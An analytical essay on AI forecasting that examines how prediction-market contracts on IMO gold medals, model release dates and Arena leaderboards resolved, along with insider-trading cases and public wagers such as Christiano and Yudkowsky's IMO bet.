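DeepMind and OpenAI both used unreleased models that wrote proofs in ordinary language. IMO graders marked DeepMind's result and the IMO's president confirmed it, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI had three former medalists grade its proofs, and they had to agree on each score, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Official grading made DeepMind's result more credible, but it was not enough to win the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize.

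In the last trades that Struct lists, No sold for as much as 99.9¢. One account spent about $300 on 300 No shares, for a possible profit of 30¢. Trades at that price leave little doubt that the contract was settling as No, but they don't show whether anyone formally disputed the outcome.

The case for No seems stronger than the case for Yes. Naming two sources would serve little purpose if any credible news report were enough, and neither source had awarded its prize for these results. The word "otherwise" also favored No, since a source that published nothing would have the same effect as one that rejected the claim. There was still a case for Yes, because most people who saw the title would have taken it to mean a gold-medal score, and the rules allow the two sources to trigger a Yes without excluding anything else.

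Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had a similar problem. Its rules required an AI to have "won the gold medal" before 2026, with confirmation from the IMO Grand Challenge Committee and XTX Markets. The description allowed training on past problems but left unclear whether a gold-level score from a closed model would count. Yes cost 30¢ around April 2025, when trading volume was $88,019. Kalshi's settlement of the contract is unconfirmed, so the price can't yet be compared with it.

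### Rules that describe the achievement

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* covered the same contest but had its own criteria for the achievement. The AI had to earn a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems within the two 4.5-hour sessions that human contestants get, without using the internet or seeing the problems beforehand. It could write in ordinary or formal language and use any amount of computing power. Reliable publications had to report the result within a month of the contest. The systems did not need to be open source, and no particular organization had to approve.

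Even this careful wording left out how many attempts the AI could make at each problem. One trader asked whether it would get only one, as a student does. Another guessed that a system writing formal proofs could make a billion attempts, since a computer can check them, but that one writing in ordinary language would get only one, since nobody would grade ten versions.

Mowshowitz quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who made a broader version of this point after the 2025 results. Tao wrote that students who would otherwise miss a bronze medal might reliably win gold if they had several days per problem, could work as a team, or had a leader who submitted only their best solution. A company could also test its model privately and say nothing if it did badly. Mowshowitz accepts these objections but thinks they matter mainly for comparing models. They can matter more for a contract, because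 the payout may depend on such details.

A contract's dates can also exclude an achievement. Another Polymarket contract, which Struct records with $211,000 in volume, paid Yes if none of five AI milestones occurred between 19 September and 31 December 2025. One of the five was "AI wins IMO gold medal". The 2025 olympiad took place two months before the window opened and the next was seven months after it closed, so that milestone could hardly have happened unless someone recognized an earlier result late. Yes ended at 99.9¢. A reader who saw only the milestones and the price might have concluded that traders thought AI was far from olympiad gold.

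### Separating the event from its recognition

A contract's chance of paying can be split into two parts:

chance of payment = chance of the event × chance that the rules recognize it, if it happens.

This assumes that the contract never pays when the event has not happened. If it might, the chance of payment also includes the chance of a mistaken payment, which is (1 − chance of the event) × (chance of payment if the event has not happened). For an olympiad gold medal, that term is close to zero.

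In spring 2025 a commenter on Manifold's question about an AI gold medal said that real-money markets were "trading much lower", at 30% against Manifold's 70%. The figures are plausible, since one copy of Manifold's question shows 69% and Kalshi's contract cost 30¢. Suppose both crowds gave AI a 70% chance of a gold-medal score, and the Manifold question's author was certain to count one. Then the chance that such a score would qualify under the real-money markets' rules is 0.30 / 0.70, or about 43%.

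Another trader gave a similar explanation, replying that the money markets were "probably about an open source AI getting gold". If so, the two crowds could have agreed completely about how good AI would be at mathematics, because they were betting on different outcomes.

The other reading is that the crowds disagreed about the event. If the money traders were sure that their contracts would recognize a gold-medal score, their 30% was a more pessimistic forecast. They had reason to be pessimistic, because leading models had just scored under 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which helps select the American team, as commenters on Manifold pointed out, although Gemini 2.5 soon scored about 25%. A mixture of the two readings fits equally well, since traders who gave the event a 50% chance, and gave their contracts a 60% chance of recognizing it, would also have arrived at 30%.

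The 43% figure also depends on Manifold's price being accurate. If the site's average midway bias of about 6 points towards Yes applied here, the event's probability would be 64% and the chance of recognition would be 47%. This correction is small compared with the gap between the two readings.

A single price doesn't show which reading is right, but the chance of recognition must be at least as high as the price, because the event can't be more than 100% likely. Anyone who bought at 30¢ to make money therefore either thought there was at least a 30% chance that a gold-medal score would count under the rules, or hadn't read the rules closely. Once the event has happened, the price measures only the chance of recognition, which ended at about 0.1% on Polymarket's 2025 contract.

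This complicates some common descriptions of the 2025 result. Mowshowitz wrote that prediction markets had thought gold unlikely, and quoted Mikhail Samin, who had bet on an AI gold medal, calling the IMO markets "incredibly underpriced". Prices of 30% were far too low as forecasts of a gold-medal score. But anyone who bought Yes on Polymarket for that reason and held it until settlement would have lost almost everything. A 30% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 when judged against the milestone and 0.09 when judged against a settlement of No, where lower is better.

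### AI scores at the 2026 olympiad

By the following summer, AI could clearly reach the gold-medal score. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the chipmaker Nvidia that officially took part in the 2026 IMO. It used three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model to propose, check and revise proofs, without outside tools. Official graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, for a total of 30. The gold cutoff was 29, as the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) also reports.

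Two Chinese systems, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0 from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), did better still and scored the full 42, AFP reported in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants also did. Companies received the problems after the students had finished, and Xiaohongshu submitted its system's solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits dots-note-3.0 with the first perfect score by an AI.

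If a contract requires a public model, it matters which system earned that score. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* explains that the certified result came from a branch of the model inside custom software that repeatedly generated and improved proofs. The version released on 14 August was different. A Manifold author who asked about "publicly accessible" AI would have to decide whether the public model was close enough to the certified system.

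The same model can earn a different medal depending on the software around it. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares models in their providers' own coding agents with the same models in a system called AutoFyn. GLM 5.2's average score rose from 20.7 to 32.0 with AutoFyn, which moved it from bronze to gold. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both setups. The tests were private. Other AI models audited the proofs, and three past IMO medalists reviewed the audits.

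The choice of grader can matter just as much when a score is near the cutoff. During the contest, Nvidia's checking models scored its submissions at about 32 points, two more than the official graders did. The error was on Problems 3 and 6, and a separate panel of models repeated it afterwards. An error of that size could have made a system that deserved 27 points look like a gold medalist. Nvidia's system also kept working after the 4.5-hour limit and found a better answer to Problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave 4 points out of 7. That would have raised the total to 33, but a contract with a time limit like Manifold's would not count the late answer.

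### The 2026 contract

Polymarket opened a new contract on 12 November 2025, before the old one expired. It kept the same wording and two sources, and changed the dates to cover 2026.

| Time in 2026 | Price of Yes | Trading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | 78¢ | $1.82 in a day | Orrery |
| Mid-May | 61¢ or 71¢, in different parts of the page | $4,776 since opening | Polymarket |
| June | 70¢ to 82¢ | About $6,000 since opening | Struct |
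| Late July | 57¢ | $60 | Orrery |
| August | 15¢ or 22¢, in different parts of the page | $10,014 since opening | Polymarket |

The price fell after AI systems had done better than the title required. If the price had depended only on how well AI did at the mathematics, Yes should have risen to nearly $1 in July. The event had already happened by August, so that month's price implies that traders saw only a 15% to 22% chance that the rules would recognize it. In June the price had implied a chance of at least 70%, and more if traders doubted that an AI would reach the score.

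An unsigned commentary on Polymarket's August page attributes the fall in price to doubts about recognition. It mentions that graders had evaluated the AI systems separately, that entry is limited to students under 20, and that no AI had formally registered as a contestant. The timing fits this explanation, but the commentary cites no trader. It also does not explain why people paid 78¢ in April for a contract that made the same promise as the 2025 version, which had traded at a tenth of a cent. Some buyers may have expected the two sources to treat the 2026 results differently, and others probably read only the contract's title.

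There were also very few traders. On its April page, Orrery warned of "open resolution ambiguity" and counted only $2,600 in standing offers. In the log of Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, somebody sold $1.68 worth of Yes shares at 57¢, and four days later somebody else bought $20 worth at about 72¢. By June the contract had attracted 99 traders. In Struct's list of recent trades, one account took the other side of every Yes purchase at 82¢, the largest of which was $16.80, by buying No at 18¢. AI then reached the milestone easily, but because of the contract's rules, the account's No shares were worth around 80¢ by August.

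The chance of recognition may have changed since August. Nvidia's team has released its two specially trained models along with the training data and code. This brings its system closer to the open model that the AIMO Prize requires than anything DeepMind or OpenAI entered in 2025. But the system writes its proofs in ordinary language, not Lean, and a high score at the IMO does not by itself win the prize.

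The contract runs until 31 December 2026. If it settles No, a June price of 82% will have a Brier score of 0.67, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The same price would score 0.03 if judged by what AI systems did in Shanghai.

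## Markets on model releases and on which company leads

The real-money exchanges regularly list two kinds of AI contract. One pays if a company releases a named model by a set date, and the other pays according to which model or company tops a public leaderboard at the end of a month. Both usually settle within weeks or months, so results accumulate much faster than for contracts on olympiad medals.

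### Release dates

Polymarket lists a model release as a ladder of contracts with different deadlines. For OpenAI's GPT-6, the deadlines in 2026 included 30 June, 31 July and several dates in August and September. The rules, set out in Struct's *Will GPT-6 be released by June 30, 2026?*, required OpenAI to make the model available to the general public. An open beta or open waitlist counted, but a closed beta or other private access did not. The June contract drew $124,322 from 687 traders and, like those for July and early August, later fell to 0¢ in Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*

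The contract for 30 September was at about 78% in July, according to 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世* (2026), a Taiwanese article that cites Yahoo Finance. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed the release because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. By 19 August the 30 September contract was at 72%, and the contract for 15 September was at 59%.

OpenAI announced the model on 3 September, but most people could not use it yet, as Schoon (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'*. Businesses on OpenAI's cybersecurity platform got it first, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*, which looks like the private access that the rules exclude. The model began reaching Business and Pro subscribers on 4 September, according to Hall (2026) in *OpenAI releasing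 major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. This wider release appears to satisfy the rules, 11 days before the 15 September deadline. If it does, the 19 August prices have Brier scores of 0.17 for 15 September and 0.08 for 30 September.

A contract with a deadline should lose value every day that nothing happens, so the fall from 78% to 72% after OpenAI's announcement doesn't necessarily mean that traders lost confidence. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) models this by assuming that the event has a constant daily rate λ, so that the chance of it happening in the next τ days is 1 − e^(−λτ). A price of 78% in July implies a rate of between 1.7% and 2.5% a day, depending on the date. At those rates, the price on 19 August, with 42 days left, should have been between 50% and 65%. It was 72%, so by this measure traders expected the release sooner than they had in July. Perhaps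 the announcement reassured them that OpenAI's model existed and was nearly ready.

This calculation is rough because companies plan their launches, so the daily chance of a release isn't constant. But it shows why the price of a release contract can fall without any bad news.

Traders were more confident about GPT-5.5 in the spring, but became nearly certain only after a leak from OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Miller (2026) reports in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* that the contract for 23 April rose from 64% a week earlier to 93% on the day. OpenAI released the model that day. The contract for 30 April was already at 89% a week before the release, so traders were confident of an April release but less sure which week it would come.

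GPT-5 followed a similar course in August 2025. Traders gave a 75% chance of release by 10 August, after hints from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and leaks to the press, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*. The model came out on the 7th. The contract for 15 August drew about $1 million from 1,104 traders, according to Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released by August 15?*

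### The monthly leaderboard contest

The leaderboard contracts settle on the text rankings of Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores on a scale like the Elo ratings in chess. A model that leads another by d points should win about 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,539 points and Google's Argon was second with 1,528, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). With an 11-point lead, Carbon should win about 51.6% of its comparisons with Argon.

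Kalshi's contract terms, *TOPMODEL*, use a column called Rank (UB), checked at 10 a.m. Eastern time on the chosen date. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Several models can therefore share first place, and Kalshi breaks ties by score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release. The model with the highest score always has at least a share of first place, because no other model's interval can lie entirely above its own, and it wins the first tiebreak. A lead of one point is enough to win, although it is almost no evidence of which model is better.

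Polymarket's contract pays on the company that owns the top model, and the exchange checks the rankings at noon, two hours after Kalshi. Its last tiebreak is the alphabetical order of company names. For December 2026, both exchanges use the rankings without "style control", Arena's adjustment for features such as length and formatting. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* reproduces a parallel contest for December 2025 that used the adjusted rankings, so two companies could have had the "top AI model" on the same day.

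The exchanges' results often differ because each Kalshi contract names a single model:

| Month in 2026 | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume | Kalshi winner | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | $22.3 million | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | $56,000 |
| July | Anthropic | $8.2 million | None of the listed models | $1.69 million |
| August | Anthropic | $3.3 million | Claude Opus 5 Max | $155,000 |
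| September | Anthropic | $4.2 million | None of the listed models | $254,000 |
| October | Google | $4.2 million | None of the listed models | $97,000 |

These figures come from DeFi Rate, and the Polymarket volumes are totals for each contest. A trader who correctly expected Anthropic to lead in July could have lost on every Claude contract Kalshi offered if the winning model wasn't listed. For the same reason, adding up the Claude prices doesn't give Anthropic's chances of leading.

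### How early the leaderboard price was right

On 25 April, Polymarket traders gave Google a 31.5% chance of leading at the end of June, according to *Google's New TPU Chips and the Competitive AI Landscape* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic had led since February. Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 10?* includes a list of live contracts that shows Anthropic's price at 87% by about 11 June. Anthropic won on 30 June, so the market had favoured the eventual winner with almost three weeks to go.

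That is less impressive than it sounds, because the leader rarely changes. Google won every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won the next eight, and Google won again in October. Someone who always picked the previous month's winner would have been right in 12 of 14 months. By early June, they would have been right in eight of nine, or 89%, about the same as the market's 87%. This suggests that traders knew little more about June than they could have learned from the earlier results.

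Later contests look similar. With about 15 days left in August, Anthropic's contract cost 97¢, according to Orrery's *Will SpaceXAI have the best AI model at the end of August*, and Anthropic won. On 24 November, when Google's models held the top three places, the price of Google's contract for the end of that month was 97.25%. The leader changed in February and October 2026, which made those months harder to predict. Predicting either change two weeks ahead would have required foresight or knowledge of an unreleased model.

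### Confirmed cases of inside trading

The dismissal at OpenAI is confirmed. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report that Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told staff about the firing in an internal message. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the bets, so it is unclear whether the bets were on release dates.

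The Google case is better documented, but the confirmed part has little to do with AI. On 27 May 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he used confidential Google data to bet on Polymarket, risking about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and making about $1.2 million (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). The bets were on which celebrities would top Google's annual list of popular searches (*Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited*, from the law firm Sidley, 2026). Google put him on leave and called the alleged use of its information a serious breach of its policies (*DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, OPB, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

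Dubach writes in a personal blog post, *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, that the same account had also made over $150,000 betting on when Google would launch Gemini 3.0. Those bets would make this an AI case, but the prosecutors' announcement does not mention them.

Wider searches of trading records suggest that insider trading is common on Polymarket, but they don't establish how much of it involves AI. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) screened over 93,000 Polymarket contracts using five signals, such as bet size and how soon before the event the trader placed the bet. The 210,718 account-contract pairs they flagged won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in unusual profit. Profitability was one of the five signals, so the selection itself may explain some of the high win rate. Mitts and Ofir also accept that some flagged trades could be coincidences.

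Skilled outsiders seem to far outnumber insiders. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, describes an analysis by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. About 3% of the accounts, or 54,000, caused most of the movement in prices toward the outcome. Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts as possible insiders. The proportions could be very different in a contract on an OpenAI launch, where a few employees know the answer.

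### Telling a leak from a good forecast

Nechepurenko's test for leakage compares the price just before the public news with the opening and final prices:

leakage score = (price before news − opening price) / (final price − opening price).

A score near 1 means that almost all of the price movement came before the news, so the score depends on which event counts as the news. In the GPT-5.5 market, the contract for 23 April was at 64% a week before the release, jumped to 93% after the Codex leak, and reached 100% after the release. Counting the release as the news gives a score of 0.29 / 0.36, or about 0.8, which looks like heavy leakage, but if the Codex leak was the news, much of that movement was an ordinary reaction to public information.

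Because of this problem, Nechepurenko could calculate a version of the score for only 88 of 12,708 candidate contracts, and only 12 of those scores held up when he changed the assumed time of the news. Contracts of the form "Will X happen by date Y?" made up 87.5% of the documented insider cases he examined, and release contracts have the same form. An insider who knows the date can buy Yes cheaply while other traders mark the price down each day.

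### The rules, and the case for letting insiders trade

Kalshi bans insider trading, and as a federally regulated exchange it must watch for fraud. *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Kalshi accused a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast of trading about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success, and that MrBeast's company then fired the editor. Kalshi's leaderboard terms set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per trader for each model. On US exchanges, this is normally the level above which the exchange can ask a trader to explain or reduce a position.

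In March 2026, Mitts and Ofir described Polymarket's legal status as a grey area. They argued that Rule 180.1, a federal anti-fraud rule for commodities, could cover employees who break a duty of confidentiality. The rule does not ban all trading on private knowledge. Someone who spots an unreleased model's name in public code has done useful research, but an employee who bets on a confidential launch date may have misused the employer's information. Two months later the government brought the Google case, the first of its kind against an employee of a public company, according to the law firm Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). In December 2025, The Information reported that more companies were making sure their bans on trading stocks with confidential information also covered prediction markets.

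The argument for allowing insiders to trade is that prediction markets exist to gather scattered knowledge, and insiders know the most. If an OpenAI employee buys Yes at 40¢ because they know the launch is on Thursday, the price moves closer to the truth and everyone who sees it is better informed. Mitts and Ofir accept that markets gather private knowledge well, but point out that the insider's profit comes from less informed traders. Those traders may leave, and market makers who expect to lose to insiders will widen the spread. Both effects make it harder for anyone else's information to affect the price.

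For release dates, the gain in accuracy also tends to come late. The suspicious bets on OpenAI's browser, for example, came less than two days before its unveiling. An insider who wants to keep buying cheaply has a reason to hide what they know until then. A price that becomes accurate two days before a launch is of little use to a business planning its next quarter.

### Why panels rarely forecast these events

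Surveying experts can take weeks, and many release contracts settle before the results are in. Organisers therefore tend to ask about capabilities years ahead, where a delay of a few weeks matters little. If a panel did forecast a launch date, it would have to use the exchange's definition of a public release for the two forecasts to be comparable. Leaderboard contracts are also hard to compare with panel forecasts, because they depend on users' votes at a particular hour, while panels usually forecast scores on fixed tests. ForecastBench includes market questions, but its superforecasters see an earlier market price before they answer.

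## Public wagers between named people

The best-known public wager on AI, between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had no money at stake. Both work on the dangers of advanced AI, and in November 2021 they had a long written exchange about how AI progress would unfold. They looked for a near-term event to which they assigned different odds, and the clearest one they found was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025.

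*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms the following February. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would reach a gold-medal score in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. They dropped the Grand Challenge's open-source requirement, which Yudkowsky had called a "foolish little real-world obstacle". Yudkowsky never raised his number, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

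Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four olympiads. He counted Problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases he counted Problem 3. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this question.

### The terms in 2025

Before the 2025 olympiad, Christiano posted much longer rules on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged a success. The AI had to solve enough problems completely, with no partial credit and with 4.5 hours for each day's three problems. It could generate many candidate proofs but had to choose one itself. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best, or adjust its system after seeing the problems. Christiano would give a company the benefit of the doubt on this if it made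 its attempt within a week. He would also accept the company's own grading if it looked defensible.

The deadline was still ambiguous. Yudkowsky had written about the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant a system that existed before the July contest. Christiano thought he would have said 10% if labs had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems until December. He accepted that Yudkowsky might claim victory on that basis, in which case they "just weren't predicting the same event".

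The ambiguity did not affect the outcome. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems in full and announced their results within a week of the contest. Christiano confirmed that an AI had met the terms, and the market settled Yes.

Neither system solved Problem 6, which is why *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes the outcome as "not super clear cut". When the two forecasts are scored separately, Yudkowsky was closer on gold, and Christiano's 4% for the hardest problem was good, with a Brier score of 0.0016.

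*AI achieves silver medal standard* (2024) reports that DeepMind's systems solved Problem 6 at that year's olympiad but took up to three days on some problems. Solving Problem 6 would not have counted even without the time limit. Christiano's rule made Problem 3 the hardest that year, because Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra, and the systems failed to solve Problem 3.

### Why Christiano thought gold was unlikely

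Christiano had been at the IMO in 2008, and at first he thought gold by 2025 was out of reach. Within the same week, he looked up past problems and medal cutoffs and raised his estimate a lot. He later said the revision was not really about forecasting AI, since AI had not changed that week. He attributed his first guess to overestimating how hard tasks are in one's own field, and to Yudkowsky having picked the question they disagreed about most.

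His final estimate depended on which problems a machine could solve. He gave a program a reasonable chance on the two easiest problems, on geometry, and on some types of equations and inequalities that mechanical methods can often solve. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems, which tend to need a new idea each time. He later estimated that a system with these skills would win gold in 10% to 20% of years, depending on which problems came up.

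If such a system had existed for all four olympiads, it would have had a 34% to 59% chance of winning at least one gold, assuming the years are independent. So Christiano's 8% makes sense only if he also doubted that anyone would build the system in time. He noted that investment in theorem proving had been low and that he had never worked in the field.

One commenter, who had served on the jury of a harder contest, thought he was too pessimistic about gold. The five easiest problems in 2015 included two in geometry and two on equations, all of which suited specialised software. A program might have scored 35 points that year even if it could not solve the combinatorics in Problem 6.

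That is close to what happened in 2025, when both systems scored 35 and failed on a combinatorics problem. Epoch AI judged in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, and that the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. Christiano was therefore right about which problem the systems would fail to solve, and about how much a medal would depend on the year's problems. He was wrong about the kind of system, since he had mainly worried about a more traditional theorem prover, and both winners were language models writing ordinary prose. Before the contest, he said that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

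### How much one bit is worth

Christiano said in advance how much credit the winner should get. The credit is the difference between the two men's logarithmic scores, with logarithms to base 2 so that the units are bits:

Yudkowsky's credit if an AI wins gold = log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

Christiano's credit if no AI wins gold = log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bit

Suppose an observer starts out trusting Yudkowsky and Christiano equally. Bayes' rule multiplies each man's weight by the probability he gave to what happened. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a probability of 0.16 and Christiano gave it 0.08, so a gold medal shifts the odds toward Yudkowsky by a factor of two, or one bit. He then gets 67% of the trust and Christiano 33%. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have got 52% and Yudkowsky 48%. Christiano stood to gain less because both men expected no gold medal.

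On average, an observer learns very little from a bet like this. If the true chance was 16%, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bit. If it was 8%, Christiano could expect to gain about 0.04 bit. The better forecaster would need 20 to 25 independent disagreements of this size to expect a one-bit lead. Christiano wrote that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better.

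Christiano's post originally added that Yudkowsky should get twice Christiano's weight if Yudkowsky won. One commenter called this "far too strong", since neither man had spent much effort on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Someone defended the arithmetic, which is correct for experts whose forecasts are averaged by weight, but gave reasons to apply it cautiously. The bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, whereas observers want to know whose general picture of AI is better. Christiano agreed that the doubling was unreasonable as advice and moved it to a footnote. He added that not updating much either way would be reasonable.

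Yudkowsky won, although he also thought gold was unlikely, at odds of more than five to one against. His Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, where lower is better, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. The credit in bits does not show that both forecasts scored worse than 50%, because it depends only on their ratio, so 67% against 33% would also have earned one bit. A commenter who posted 30% on Christiano's page, and called it "just an intuition", finished 0.9 bits ahead of Yudkowsky and 1.9 ahead of Christiano.

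### Wagers for money

Kelvin, a bettor on the discussion site LessWrong, was more confident. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes his wager at even stakes against Michael Vassar in early 2023. Closed systems counted, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to rule on any dispute. Kelvin later wrote that he had put the chance above 50%. The 2025 results met his terms.

Kelvin expected success to come from combining a language model's intuition with a search algorithm like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. DeepMind's 2024 silver-medal system used the AlphaZero algorithm, but general language models won the 2025 gold medals. The payout did not depend on whether his reasoning was right.

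The most detailed wager came from two sceptics. In April 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded to a post that gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen by a deadline:

- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a test of general knowledge
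- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- a score above 80% on the hardest programming problems in a benchmark called APPS
- a gold-medal score at the IMO, on Christiano's terms
- a training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion
- a robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed
- Tesla cars that drive themselves with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

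Two people accepted the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500 that at least two milestones would be met by the start of 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 that at least two would be met by the start of 2030. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023. Barnett did not think he had strictly lost yet, but he expected to and wanted to settle the matter.

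Barnett lost the bet and explained what he had got wrong. He had relied on other people's descriptions of how hard the MATH problems were. When a model did unexpectedly well on them, he downloaded the problems and found that many needed only routine calculation. He also found that the size of training runs had been doubling every six months, fast enough to pass his threshold if the trend had continued. He still thought he was right about the dishwashing robot. He moved his forecast for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047, but he did not accept his opponents' view of the next few years.

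Two other wagers from this period also favoured the person who expected faster progress. In 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader that image generators would soon follow prompts with several interacting details. He declared victory within months, withdrew the claim when readers disputed the pictures, and claimed victory again in 2025 with a newer model. In early 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Barnett that no AI would earn As on five of six of Caplan's exams by 2029. Barnett took the optimistic side this time, and GPT-4 got an A on one of Caplan's midterms that March.

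### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The bet between Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, is still open. Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by that date. Some are things an ordinary adult can do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Others include writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

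A panel of judges will decide, and may take months. They can count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it, as long as building one would take roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This rule avoids a problem with many contracts, which pay No when a capability exists but no one has demonstrated it. It also gives the judges a lot of discretion.

Brundage and Marcus agreed that the loser would donate to a charity of the winner's choice, with Brundage giving $20,000 if he loses and Marcus giving $2,000 if he does. In an early count, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* favoured Marcus by 83% to 17%, but that forecast is too old to show who is ahead now. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted during 2025 that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of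 that year.

### What the odds reveal about belief

Barnett and Besiroglu risked $500 to win $1,500 on the 2030 bet, so they needed a 25% chance of winning to break even. Helm-Burger, who took the other side, needed a 75% chance. Barnett said he expected to lose but thought the odds made the bet worthwhile.

The odds of a bet can leave out much of what the bettors believe, as a wager on a crash in the AI industry shows. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) define a crash by the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia up to the end of 2026. The table compares each side's break-even chance with the bettors' stated beliefs.

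| Bettor and side | Risks | Could win | Break-even chance | Stated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu: at most one milestone by 2030 | $500 | $1,500 | 25% | Barnett: below 50% |
| Kelvin: AI gold by 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% | Above 50% |
| Remmelt: AI market crash by end of 2026 | $5,000 | $25,000 | 16.7% | About 25%, later 12.5% |
| Marcus: no such crash | $25,000 | $5,000 | 83.3% | About 96% |

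The odds of the crash bet imply a 16.7% chance of a crash, which matched neither man's estimate. Remmelt later lowered his estimate from 25% to about 12.5%, which turned his expected gain of $2,500 into an expected loss of $1,250. He kept to the bet, whereas a trader on an exchange could have sold the position.

The odds are an even weaker guide to the bettors' beliefs in the Marcus–Brundage bet. In an ordinary bet at these odds, Brundage would need a better than 91% chance of winning to break even. But both men have promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the result only decides who chooses the charity. In their post, they also warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which he had good reason to accept even if he was almost certain of winning.

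Refusing a bet also reveals little about what someone believes. Commenters pointed out that someone who gave short timelines a 30% chance had no reason to take Barnett and Besiroglu's even-money offer. The 2030 version would tie up $1,500 for almost eight years to win $500, a return of under 4% a year even for someone certain to win. People who expect a catastrophe also have little use for winnings paid after it.

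### Which bets people make, and which ones settle

Most of these bettors come from the small community around LessWrong, and they chose both their opponents and their questions. One commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have given a higher probability than Yudkowsky's 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual view. Christiano's loss is therefore weak evidence of how experts in general would have done.

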